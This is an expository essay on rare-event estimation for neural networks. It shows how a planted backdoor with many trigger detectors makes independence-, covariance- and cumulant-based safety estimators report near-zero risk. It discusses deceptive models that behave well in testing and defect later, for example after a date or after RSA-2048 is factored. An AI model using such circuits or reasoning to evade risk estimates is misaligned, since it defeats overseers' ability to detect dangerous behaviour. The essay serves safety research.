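# Planted Backdoor Circuits That Make Independence-Based Rare-Event Estimates Near Zero

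## Estimating how often a network produces an output too rare to sample

Developers learn how a trained neural network behaves mostly by running it on many inputs and counting the bad outputs. This works for failures that occur once in a hundred or ten thousand inputs, but not for an output so rare that it won't appear in any practical number of runs. Such an output can still matter, either because a single occurrence would do serious harm or because the conditions that produce it become more common once people start using the network. A rare-event estimate is an estimate of how often a network produces such an output on a stated distribution of inputs.

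The usual formal statement of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of experiments by a non-profit group that works on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). Let M be the network, D a probability distribution over inputs, and C a yes-or-no test on outputs, which equals 1 when an output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate efficiently

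P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn at random from D,

even when this number is too small to detect by drawing inputs and looking.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an earlier and more speculative piece, M is an engineering assistant that takes a project description and outputs a proposed action, and C is a "catastrophe detector" that flags any action leading to large-scale harm. The Center acknowledges that it does not know how to build a reliable detector of that sort, and the estimation problem takes C as given. The experiments used a much simpler M and C. M was a language model of one, two or four layers that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and C checked whether the prediction was one particular token. The inputs were strings of hexadecimal digits in one case and Python fragments ending in a colon in another. The experimenters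 chose target tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, rare enough to make estimation difficult but common enough that brute-force sampling could still supply the right answers for comparison.

### Why counting fails

If a network produces some output once in a billion inputs and a tester runs it 100,000 times, the expected number of hits is 100,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.0001. The tester would see no hits in about 9,999 of every 10,000 such tests, the same result as for a network with a true rate of zero. By a standard statistical rule, n independent runs without a hit exclude rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 3 in 100,000, which is 30,000 times the true rate. The tester would need a billion runs to expect a single hit, and about a hundred billion to estimate the rate to within ten percent. If the same network then handled a trillion queries after release, it would produce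 the output about a thousand times.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if a million samples contain no bad behaviour, the rate on that distribution cannot be much more than one in a million. But those samples hardly help to distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in a trillion.

### What the number is for

Developers usually address rare failures with adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for inputs that make the network fail, and the developers train the network on those inputs until the failures stop. This requires finding at least one such input, which can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular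 output, but treating the output bits as coin flips gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for how often that output occurs on random inputs.

One reason to care about events this rare is that large-scale use can make them eventually certain to occur, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The other main reason is that inputs change between testing and deployment. A model may misbehave only under a condition that is very rare in testing but common in deployment. In the interview, Filan proposed a system that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu supposed that training runs only to day 40 and deployment to day 60, so the behaviour would appear in deployment without ever having appeared in training.

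The example also shows that the estimate depends heavily on D. If D contains only dates up to day 40, the true probability is zero, and a perfect estimator would return zero. The estimate becomes useful only when D gives some probability, however small, to later dates. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the training distribution by adding noise, or using a red team's procedure for generating inputs as D and estimating how likely that procedure is to succeed, even if it never has. It concedes that if testers do not know about the dangerous input and cannot synthesise it, their D may miss it, and then no estimate on D will help.

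Much of the Center's interest comes from deceptive alignment, in which a harmful model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Such a model has to tell training from deployment, and it will presumably get this wrong occasionally. A benign model is unlikely to take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher rate of catastrophic output during testing, though both rates may be minute. If that argument is right, an estimator could still distinguish the two kinds of model even if its estimates were off by a factor of a hundred. It would fail if it gave an estimate near zero for a network that contains a working mechanism for producing the catastrophic output.

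### The presumption of independence

Estimating the probability of an event without observing it requires reasoning from the parts of a computation to the whole, which is difficult because the parts interact. The individual probabilities of two events do not determine how often they happen together. Two rare events might never coincide, or one might occur every time the other does.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, adopt a default for this situation. If someone has estimates for P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related, they should presume independence and estimate

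P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For numerical quantities X and Y, the same default is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], where E is the average value. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this form in 2012. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman states it as a presumption that two random variables are independent until someone presents an argument to the contrary.

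Number theorists routinely make estimates by treating events as independent. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the primality of x and x+2 were independent, about N/(ln N)² pairs (x, x+2) below N would consist of two primes. This is a decent guess, and the corrections mathematicians have since found raise it by only about 30 percent in total. For example, if x is a prime above 2, then x+2 is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. The same reasoning fails for pairs (x, x+1). It gives the same count, which implies that there are infinitely many such pairs, but (2, 3) is the only one because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

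Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate can be wrong. It can miss by chance, as when a short interval contains no twin primes although the expected number is one, or because the reasoning overlooked a connection. The method's probabilities account only for chance, so even a probability of 1 doesn't rule out an overlooked connection. The argument about consecutive integers assigned that probability to a false conclusion.

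A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess at the statement's probability. Another version estimates the value of a quantity. A heuristic estimator gives an answer even with no arguments and revises it as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker returns "unknown" until it receives a complete proof or disproof. Suppose a first argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k internal values are all 1, and that each value is 1 half the time, with no apparent relation to the others. The estimate should be about 2⁻ᵏ. If a second argument shows that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double.

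The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contains about the smallest example in which the default assumption of independence gives the wrong answer. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) takes three random bits. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so multiplying gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets and only three bits have to be 1.

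### A best guess and not a bound

Certified robustness means proving that a network's output cannot change in some specified way for any input in a specified region. A correct certificate stays correct whatever anyone later discovers about the network. A heuristic estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is not an upper bound on the true rate, and one good argument may raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

An estimate is weaker than a proof, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that we should expect formal proofs for even very simple properties of very small models. A proof has to rule out every possible hidden correlation, while an estimate has to account only for the ones somebody has noticed. The drawback is that considering more arguments can make an estimate less accurate. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing else known about them, so that the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A =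 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Somebody who picks arguments to mislead can do this systematically.

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable general heuristic estimator should have, and reports that none was known to have all six. The paper's own candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks how groups of quantities vary together, but it does not respect some simple proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is hard to meet for a method that multiplies probabilities by default, because anyone who can describe in advance a class of networks for which its estimates are always too low has found a predictable error.

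### Where multiplication works

When the independence is real, the gain over sampling is enormous. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines that someone has studied the inside of C and found that it flags an output only if three separate conditions, or predicates, all hold. Study of M and D has shown in addition that the three are independent on inputs drawn from D, up to small accidental variation. Each is true one time in a million. Then

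P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling the combined event would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the predicates one at a time takes about three million. Three million is a bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million predicate has a better than one in three chance of never occurring in a million runs. A hundred million runs per predicate would be enough to estimate each factor to within about ten percent, and would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

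The multiplication in this example is justified because somebody examined the structure and found a reason for the three conditions to be independent. Somebody who had not examined it could do the same multiplication and get the same number. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a case closer to the second situation, in which a detector flags an action when it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of the network drives each direction, and each feature is active one time in a hundred, the Alignment Research Center estimates the joint probability as (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. The individual rates alone are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 1/100, so getting 10⁻⁴⁰ rather than 10⁻² depends entirely on the assumption about how the features are related.

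An estimator that fills in unknown joint behaviour in this way is an independence-based estimator. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is one that researchers have tried on real networks. It records the network's internal values just before the final step on n inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as though the two were independent, which turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. The Alignment Research Center reports that in experiments on small language models it beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that search for inputs producing the target token. Parulekar and Liu point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and they found that the resulting distortion mostly made rare events look too common. Presuming independence can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, depending on how the parts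 are actually related.

### Backdoors, triggers and planted circuits

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone may have planted it by editing the weights or by adding doctored examples to the training data. The day-50 system that Filan proposed works similarly, with the date as its trigger.

Many triggers have several parts. For example, a trigger could be a sequence of eight unusual words at fixed places in a prompt. The planted circuit is the small part of the network that recognises this sequence and forces the planted output. In a simple design, it has one detector unit for each word. A unit is a single node of the network, which computes a number from the values in the previous layer. A detector unit outputs a high number, or "fires", when its word is in its place, and otherwise outputs zero. Another unit adds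 up the eight numbers. The sum exceeds this unit's threshold only when all eight detectors fire, and the unit then pushes the planted output above every alternative.

In ordinary text, each of the eight words occasionally appears in its position independently of the other seven. When the trigger is present, it causes all eight detector units to fire together. An estimator that multiplies the eight separate firing rates therefore gives a figure far below the trigger's actual rate.

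## How a trigger detector drives the estimate towards zero

A constructed example with twenty detector units shows how large this error can be. The circuit has the same design as the eight-word one, except that each detector outputs exactly 1 when it fires. The threshold unit adds the twenty outputs, subtracts 19 and replaces any negative result with 0. It therefore outputs 1 when all twenty detectors fire and 0 otherwise. The network produces the planted output when the threshold unit outputs 1.

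On the stated input distribution, each detector fires on 1% of inputs. The whole trigger appears with probability q = 10⁻⁹ and turns on all twenty detectors. On every other input, the detectors fire independently.

### The arithmetic

An independence-based estimator takes the twenty firing rates and multiplies them:

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The true rate has two parts, because all twenty detectors can fire either when the trigger is present or by coincidence. Let r be the rate at which a detector fires when the trigger is absent. The overall rate is 1%, so q + (1 − q)r = 0.01, which gives r = 0.00999999901. Then

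P(all twenty fire) = q + (1 − q)r²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The estimate is too low by a factor of 10³¹ because it leaves out the trigger, which accounts for essentially all of the true rate. It closely matches the rate at which the twenty detectors fire together by coincidence.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day from the stated distribution, this network would produce the planted output about once a day. The estimate implies that it would do so about once every 3 × 10²⁸ years.

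The product (1/100)²⁰ comes from the Alignment Research Center's example of a detector with 20 directions, where it illustrates a good estimate. The Center hopes that researchers who understand a network's internals can get such estimates by finding the relevant patterns, collecting data on each and presuming they are independent.

Somebody could find all twenty detectors in the constructed network, work out that the threshold unit requires every one of them, measure each firing rate accurately, and still get 10⁻⁴⁰ by following that procedure. They couldn't detect the problem from the firing rates, because in a million runs each detector fires about 10,000 times, give or take 100, and the trigger's expected contribution to that count is 0.001. The trigger also barely changes the covariances between pairs of detectors.

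Adjusting the estimate afterwards would not help, because the estimator returns 10⁻⁴⁰ both for this network and for a second one whose true rate is 10⁻⁴⁰. The second network has the same wiring and firing rates, but on its inputs the twenty detectors are independent. The Center hopes to use such estimates to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. That could still work if the estimates were off by a factor of a hundred, but only if the deceptive model got the higher estimate.

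### What each extra detector does

Suppose the backdoor's designer adds a twenty-first detector, which also fires on 1% of inputs and always fires when the trigger is present. The estimate falls from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁴². The network still produces the planted output whenever the trigger appears, so the true rate stays at 10⁻⁹. The table gives the figures for circuits of various sizes, with the same firing rates and q.

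| Detectors | Estimate | True rate | True rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00001 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 11 |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10³¹ |
| 21 | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁹ | 10³³ |

If each of n detectors fires at rate p, the estimate is pⁿ and the true rate is close to q + pⁿ. For small n, the detectors all fire by chance more often than the trigger appears, so the estimate is reasonably accurate. Once pⁿ falls below q, which happens here between four and five detectors, the true rate levels off near q while the estimate keeps shrinking. The true rate is then about q/pⁿ times the estimate, a factor that grows exponentially with n.

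We can also see this by building up the joint probability one detector at a time. It equals the probability that the first detector fires, times the probability that the second fires given that the first did, and so on. The presumption of independence sets every one of these factors to 0.01. The early factors are close to that. Given that three detectors have fired, a fourth fires with probability 0.011. But given four, a fifth fires with probability 0.1, and given five, a sixth fires with probability 0.91. Five chance firings are so unlikely that the trigger is now the probable explanation, and if the trigger is present, the remaining detectors are certain to fire. From the seventh detector on, the true factors are almost exactly 1, but the estimator still multiplies by 0.01 for each one.

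All twenty detectors fire together more often than exactly seven do, but counting how many fire at once would not reveal this in any practical test. An average of 0.2 detectors fire per input. Exactly three fire on about one input in a thousand, exactly five on about one in 750,000, and exactly seven on about one in 1.5 billion. A tester with a million runs would probably never see more than five fire at once, and would reasonably conclude from the trend that all twenty never do.

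### Twenty independent bits

Now replace the inputs with strings of twenty independent fair bits, and let each detector fire when its bit is 1. The threshold unit is the same. Each detector fires half the time, so the estimate is

(1/2)²⁰ = 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

and this is also exactly the true rate, because one string out of 1,048,576 consists entirely of ones. A hundred million runs would produce about 95 hits and confirm it.

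The estimate can be accurate even if somebody planted the circuit. Suppose the trigger is a secret twenty-bit password and each detector checks whether one bit matches. On uniformly random strings, each bit matches half the time regardless of the others, so the estimated and true probabilities of the trigger are again both 2⁻²⁰. Multiplying the detectors' probabilities fails on the earlier network because its input distribution produces the complete trigger far more often than its parts would occur together by chance.

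An estimator that uses only the threshold unit and the detectors' separate firing rates can't distinguish these cases, because the wiring between the detectors and the threshold unit is identical in both. It would also need information about what makes the detectors fire, either from the input distribution or from the layers that feed the detectors.

### A right estimate for the wrong distribution

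Suppose that after release, someone who knows the twenty-bit password puts it into one query in a thousand. The network then produces the planted output about a thousand times as often as estimated. The estimate of 2⁻²⁰ was still correct for uniformly random strings, which were what the testers had asked about.

This failure differs from the one in the twenty-detector example. There, the stated distribution already contained the trigger once in a billion inputs, so 10⁻⁴⁰ was wrong, and a better estimator could in principle have returned 10⁻⁹. In the password case, as with the day-50 system tested only on dates up to day 40, the testers would need to estimate the probability under a different distribution. Both failures can produce the same number. If the testers in the twenty-detector example had specified a distribution in which the twenty parts of the trigger always occur independently,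 10⁻⁴⁰ would have been correct but still useless for forecasting what happens once somebody starts typing the trigger.

The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the input distribution, but this helps only up to a point. At the extreme, a uniform distribution includes every dangerous input, but most of its inputs may look nothing like the dangerous ones that occur in practice. A deceptive system might also wait for an input that it expects and the testers do not, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will eventually solve. The Center hopes to handle such cases by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate incorporates any reason the system has to expect a certain input.

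*Low Probability Estimation*, a critical essay by a former researcher at the Center (distinct from the Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*), illustrates the cryptographic case with an example credited to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number whose two prime factors are unknown. An AI system could behave well until it sees the factors and then attempt a coup. Humanity will eventually have enough computing power to find the factors, and the system can check them by multiplication. But any distribution that testers construct beforehand will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability. A random 1,024-bit string would be one of them with probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate would therefore be astronomically low, and the author expects that training the system to reduce the estimate would not affect the plan. According to the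 author, the Center acknowledges the problem and nobody has yet proposed a solution.

Testers are in a better position when they can approach the trigger gradually. One of the Center's proposals is to choose the input distribution that makes the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible, then train the network to lower it. An independence-based estimator would be quite useful for this on the constructed network. If the testers can find inputs that raise each detector's firing rate from 1% to 50%, the product of the twenty rates goes from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about one in a million, and at 90% it reaches 12%. The search can raise the rates separately, without ever finding an input on which all twenty detectors fire. Testers who can vary the distribution could therefore use the estimator to expose the planted circuit, even though it is hopeless on a fixed distribution.

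This would not work for RSA-2048, because nearly correct factors are as useless as any other wrong guess. *Low Probability Estimation* also expresses doubt about the search in general. In its view, it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict that the system might misbehave on that distribution without being able to point to a particular input.

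### Networks that nobody tampered with

A network can contain this pattern without having a backdoor. Many facts about an input can only be inferred from signs that are each unreliable alone. A network infers such a fact better by combining several signs, which occur together because the fact produces them all.

Suppose a network has to recognise legal contracts, which make up 0.5% of the pages it reads. It has ten units, one for each of ten signs of a contract, such as numbered clauses or the word "hereinafter". Each sign appears on 90% of contracts and a little over 0.5% of other pages, so it appears on 1% of pages overall. A page with one particular sign has a 45% chance of being a contract, and a page with two particular signs has a 99% chance. Training will therefore tend to produce a network that adds up the signs, even though nobody intended to build anything like a trigger detector.

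Under the presumption of independence, the estimated chance that all ten signs appear on one page is (1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. The true chance is about 0.005 × 0.9¹⁰, or one page in 570. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, even though the common cause is imperfect and only about a third of contracts show all ten signs.

The mistake would be harmless here, because a few thousand runs would expose it. Sampling doesn't help when the common cause of the signs is too rare to show up in the samples, as with the trigger that appears once in a billion inputs. A deceptive model would have to judge from many small clues whether it is still being tested, and those clues would also have a common cause.

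An estimator may or may not be able to learn about the common cause from the network, depending on where the information is. *Low Probability Estimation* supposes that a system behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Testers can draw at most 10,000 samples, and each property has appeared in only two of them. If the three properties are presumed independent, the estimated probability that a prompt has all of them is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But very unkind prompts may well be more likely than others to be untrue. If one prompt in a million had all three properties, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 125,000, and the 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain no such prompt.

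The essay's author points out that this correlation exists in the world's prompts but may not be represented in the model, so examining the weights might not reveal it. By the author's account, the Center considers this acceptable because the estimator should pick up the correlation if the weights represent it, and otherwise does not need information that the model lacks. The author finds this reasonable but thinks the estimates then have little practical use in ordinary cases, because a model usually does not represent how often something will set off its random misbehaviour. The argument is stronger against forecasting accidental failures than against detecting deliberate ones, since a model that misbehaves in response to a particular signal must at least contain some means of recognising it.

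### The objection from consistency checks

When the Alignment Research Center published *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* in September 2024, a commenter online asked how it would be feasible to track all the correlations in a large network. The commenter estimated that tracking even those between pairs of layers would take about as much compute as training the network, and probably much more.

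Mark Xu replied that the goal was, roughly, to do only the work that training had already done. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, selected the values of some correlations and left others more or less random. Xu proposed tracking the selected correlations and treating the rest as random. He hoped that the network's behaviour does not depend on the exact values of correlations that training never controlled, so that an estimator could ignore those values and still predict the same behaviour.

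The Center's piece gives some support for this with logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and every condition must hold. A typical condition involves three variables and fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so it holds with probability 7/8. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact average over randomly chosen formulas, though it may be wrong for any single one. For 100 conditions the product is about 1.6 in a million. But if somebody deliberately chose a formula in which every condition holds whenever the variable x₁ is true, at least half of all settings would satisfy it. The product is wrong here because the formula was not chosen at random, and x₁ is a common cause of the conditions holding.

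By this standard, an estimator needs to track the correlations among the twenty detectors. If somebody planted the circuit by adding doctored examples to the training data, then training selected the detectors precisely because they fire together on the trigger. Xu's reply identifies the right correlations, but it does not explain how an estimator would recognise them in a finished network, or how it would handle a circuit that somebody had edited in by hand after training. The idea is also hard to define. The researcher who wrote *Low Probability Estimation* spent a year at the Center trying to understand what it would mean for an estimator to have as much information as gradient descent has, and still could not explain it.

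The commenter's next message raised the problem of common causes. Suppose that a model plans to defect once somebody factors RSA-2048, and that it runs N different consistency checks to avoid being fooled. If somebody has factored the number, all N checks pass together. An estimator that doesn't account for the common cause will underestimate the risk by a factor exponential in N. In the constructed example, N is 20 and each check passes 1% of the time. This error would remain even if the distribution gave the factoring of RSA-2048 a realistic probability, so such a model could defeat the estimate in two ways. The commenter expected the pattern to be relatively common in ordinary networks too, wherever they infer a single cause from many pieces of evidence.

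Ignoring correlations can also make the estimate too high. The commenter's example was a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions to help somebody with a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. Suppose the model writes weapon instructions on one input in 10,000, and a tenth of all its outputs contain technical instructions that would work. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 100,000 chance of working weapon instructions, but the true rate is zero because the two never occur together. A developer relying on the estimate might reject a safe model, or might be unable to tell it from a dangerous one whose true rate is one in 100,000. To avoid this error, the estimator would have to capture how the model distinguishes fake instructions from real ones.

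An overestimate can't be off by more than the estimate itself. If an estimator multiplies twenty factors of 1/100, its result can be too high by at most 10⁻⁴⁰, which is negligible. But it can be too low by almost 1/100, since the detectors might always fire together. Overestimates are therefore a practical problem mainly when the factors are few or large. When many small factors produce an estimate near zero, only an underestimate could matter.

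The commenter thought the Center's project was fairly unlikely to succeed, because it needs very accurate estimates and plans to get them without using the flexible intelligence of people or language models. But the commenter did not claim to have proved it impossible. Gradient descent is a mechanical procedure, and it produced whatever understanding the network has, so another mechanical procedure might recover enough of that understanding to give accurate estimates. Xu also thought it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". He wrote that the Center was open to learning some things empirically and leaving only the last step, producing the estimate, to the algorithm.

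## What estimators based on means, covariances and cumulants see

The estimator in the previous section used only twenty firing rates. Other estimators use the network's weights to compute a summary of each layer's activations, the values that its units output. They start with a summary of the input distribution and compute each layer's summary from the one before it, through to the output, without running the network on any input. These methods differ mainly in how much information each summary includes.

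Most of this work concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, which gives each unit a weighted sum, and then applies a fixed function to each sum. The function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, as the threshold unit in the twenty-detector circuit does. The weighted sums are easy to handle, and most of the approximation happens at the ReLU.

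All the calculations below for the twenty detectors are constructed examples. They give each estimator the detectors' exact statistics, which in practice it would have to derive from earlier layers with some error.

### Mean propagation

Christiano and colleagues describe the weakest method, mean propagation, for circuits made of additions and multiplications. It stores only an estimate of each value's mean. It adds the means at each addition, which is always correct, and multiplies them at each multiplication, which is correct only if the two values are uncorrelated. For example, if z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

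The product of the twenty detectors' outputs is 1 when they all fire and 0 otherwise. Mean propagation estimates the product's average as 10⁻⁴⁰, the same estimate as before.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for MLPs that also stores the average variance of each layer's units. This version treats the weighted sum entering each unit in the next layer as a Gaussian (a bell curve) and calculates the sum's variance from the layer average. The threshold unit adds twenty outputs, so the method gives its sum twenty times the average variance. In a layer that contains only the twenty detectors, this is 0.198, which is almost exactly right. But if the layer has 256 units and the other 236 each have a variance of 1, the sum's variance comes out at about 18, and the estimated probability that all twenty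 detectors fire is about 3.5 in a million. This is 3,500 times too high, but the error has nothing to do with the trigger, because the method would return the same number if the detectors were independent.

### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation models each layer's activations as a multivariate Gaussian, which is fully determined by its means and covariances. For a layer of 256 units, it stores 256 means, 256 variances and 32,640 covariances, one for each pair of units.

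If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution. The ReLU step isn't, because a Gaussian with its negative values replaced by 0 is no longer a Gaussian. The estimator computes the means and covariances of the result and carries on with a new Gaussian that has those means and covariances. For a unit whose weighted sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

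μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. The covariances are harder, since an exact answer requires numerical integration for every pair. Wu and colleagues use a shortcut, which for the ReLU multiplies the old covariance of two units by the probability that the first has a positive sum and by the probability that the second does.

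*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) describes this as alternating between exact deduction and projection, which replaces a complicated distribution with the nearest one from a simpler family. "Nearest" means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution fits another. Among Gaussians, the one with the same means and covariances as the true distribution has the lowest KL divergence from it.

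Covariance propagation can estimate the probability of some extremely rare events. In one of Gabriel Wu's examples, a network computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard normal x. Its output is positive about once in 10²³ inputs, too rarely for sampling to detect, but covariance propagation can calculate the probability directly because x is Gaussian. The method becomes less accurate as activations become less Gaussian, and a detector that outputs 0 on 99% of inputs and 1 on the rest is very far from Gaussian.

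### The calculation for twenty detectors

Let p = 0.01 be a detector's firing rate and q = 10⁻⁹ the trigger's rate. The covariance of two detectors is the probability that both fire minus p². Using the figures in the previous section, this comes to

q(1 − p)²/(1 − q) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Each detector has variance p(1 − p) = 0.0099, so the correlation between two of them is about 10⁻⁷. Detecting a correlation this small in any one pair by sampling would take on the order of 10¹⁴ runs, but we assume that covariance propagation has derived it exactly.

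The sum of the twenty outputs has mean 0.2. Its variance is the sum of twenty individual variances and 380 covariances (each of the 190 pairs counts twice), which comes to 0.1980004, so its standard deviation is about 0.445. A Gaussian can take fractional values, so we need a cut-off for "all twenty fire", and 19.5 is a reasonable choice. This is 43 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹⁰ of exceeding it. Cut-offs of 19 and 20 would give 10⁻³⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁴³².

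Covariance propagation, the more sophisticated method, therefore gives a far worse estimate than the plain product, 10⁻⁴⁰. Most of the extra error comes from the Gaussian's tail, which falls off much too quickly for a sum of a few rare events. Even if the detectors were independent and 10⁻⁴⁰ were the true rate, covariance propagation would still return about 10⁻⁴¹⁰. The trigger increases the variance by only about two parts in a million, which raises the estimate by less than 0.2%.

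A cleverer use of the same means and covariances would not solve the problem, because they are compatible with true rates of both 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose that instead of one trigger there were 190 unrelated causes, one for each pair of detectors, each making its pair fire about once in a billion inputs. With suitable rates, the detectors would have exactly the same means and covariances as before. But all twenty would fire together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴⁰, because no single cause would affect more than two of them.

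### Cumulant propagation

To tell these two cases apart, an estimator needs information about groups larger than pairs. Cumulants provide it. The joint cumulant of several variables, written κ, is the part of their average product that the smaller groups among them don't account for. For three variables,

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The average of a product of variables is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups. Each term in the sum is the product of the groups' joint cumulants.

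Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants of all groups of up to K variables and sets those of larger groups to zero. Christiano and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the presumption of independence, in which we assume that a group of n variables has no "n-way interactions" until somebody points one out. The third and higher cumulants of a Gaussian are all zero, so K = 2 corresponds to covariance propagation.

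In the twenty-detector circuit, the joint cumulant of any k different detectors is approximately q × 0.99ᵏ. It is 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a pair, 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a trio and 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all twenty. The common cause contributes almost as much to the cumulant of all twenty detectors as to that of a pair, so an estimator that stops at any order below twenty leaves out cumulants that are not negligible.

Suppose an estimator has the exact cumulants for every group of up to K detectors, sets the rest to zero and uses the formula to estimate the average product of the twenty outputs. The table gives its estimates and the number of groups of each size in a 256-unit layer. The true rate is 10⁻⁹.

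| Largest group tracked (K) | Groups of this size in a 256-unit layer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 2 | 32,640 | 1.002 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 3 | 2.8 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 4 | 175 million | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 19 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The estimate is still too low by a factor of more than 5 at K = 19, because it omits the joint cumulant of all twenty detectors, which makes up 82% of the true rate. At K = 4, the highest order that Wu and colleagues tested, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁴.

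These figures assume that the circuit multiplies the detectors' outputs. The constructed network adds them, so its estimator would work with the cumulants of the sum instead, and the trigger would become noticeable at a lower order. The trigger adds about 10⁻⁹ × 19.8ᵏ to the sum's kth cumulant, a term that grows quickly with k because the trigger pushes the sum so far above its mean. This raises the fourth cumulant by less than 0.1%, but it raises the seventh from about 0.09 to about 1.3. An estimator that tracked seven-way cumulants would therefore have strong evidence that the sum is occasionally very large, even if it couldn't calculate exactly how often all twenty detectors fire. But a 256-unit layer has about 10¹³ groups of seven units to track, and a rarer trigger would become noticeable only at a higher order.

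### Choosing which groups to track

In the basic algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the work of tracking every group grows like nᴷ⁺¹ per layer of n units. For K of 3 or more, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to nᴷ. With 256 units and K = 20, that is still about 10⁴⁸ operations per layer.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation, in which the estimator is given an argument listing the groups worth tracking. The estimator computes the cumulants of those groups and sets all others to zero. An argument that listed the twenty detectors, together with the groups in earlier layers that determine their joint cumulant, could correct the estimate with a manageable amount of computation. But the estimator doesn't choose the list, so somebody has to find the right set of twenty among 3 × 10²⁹ possible sets.

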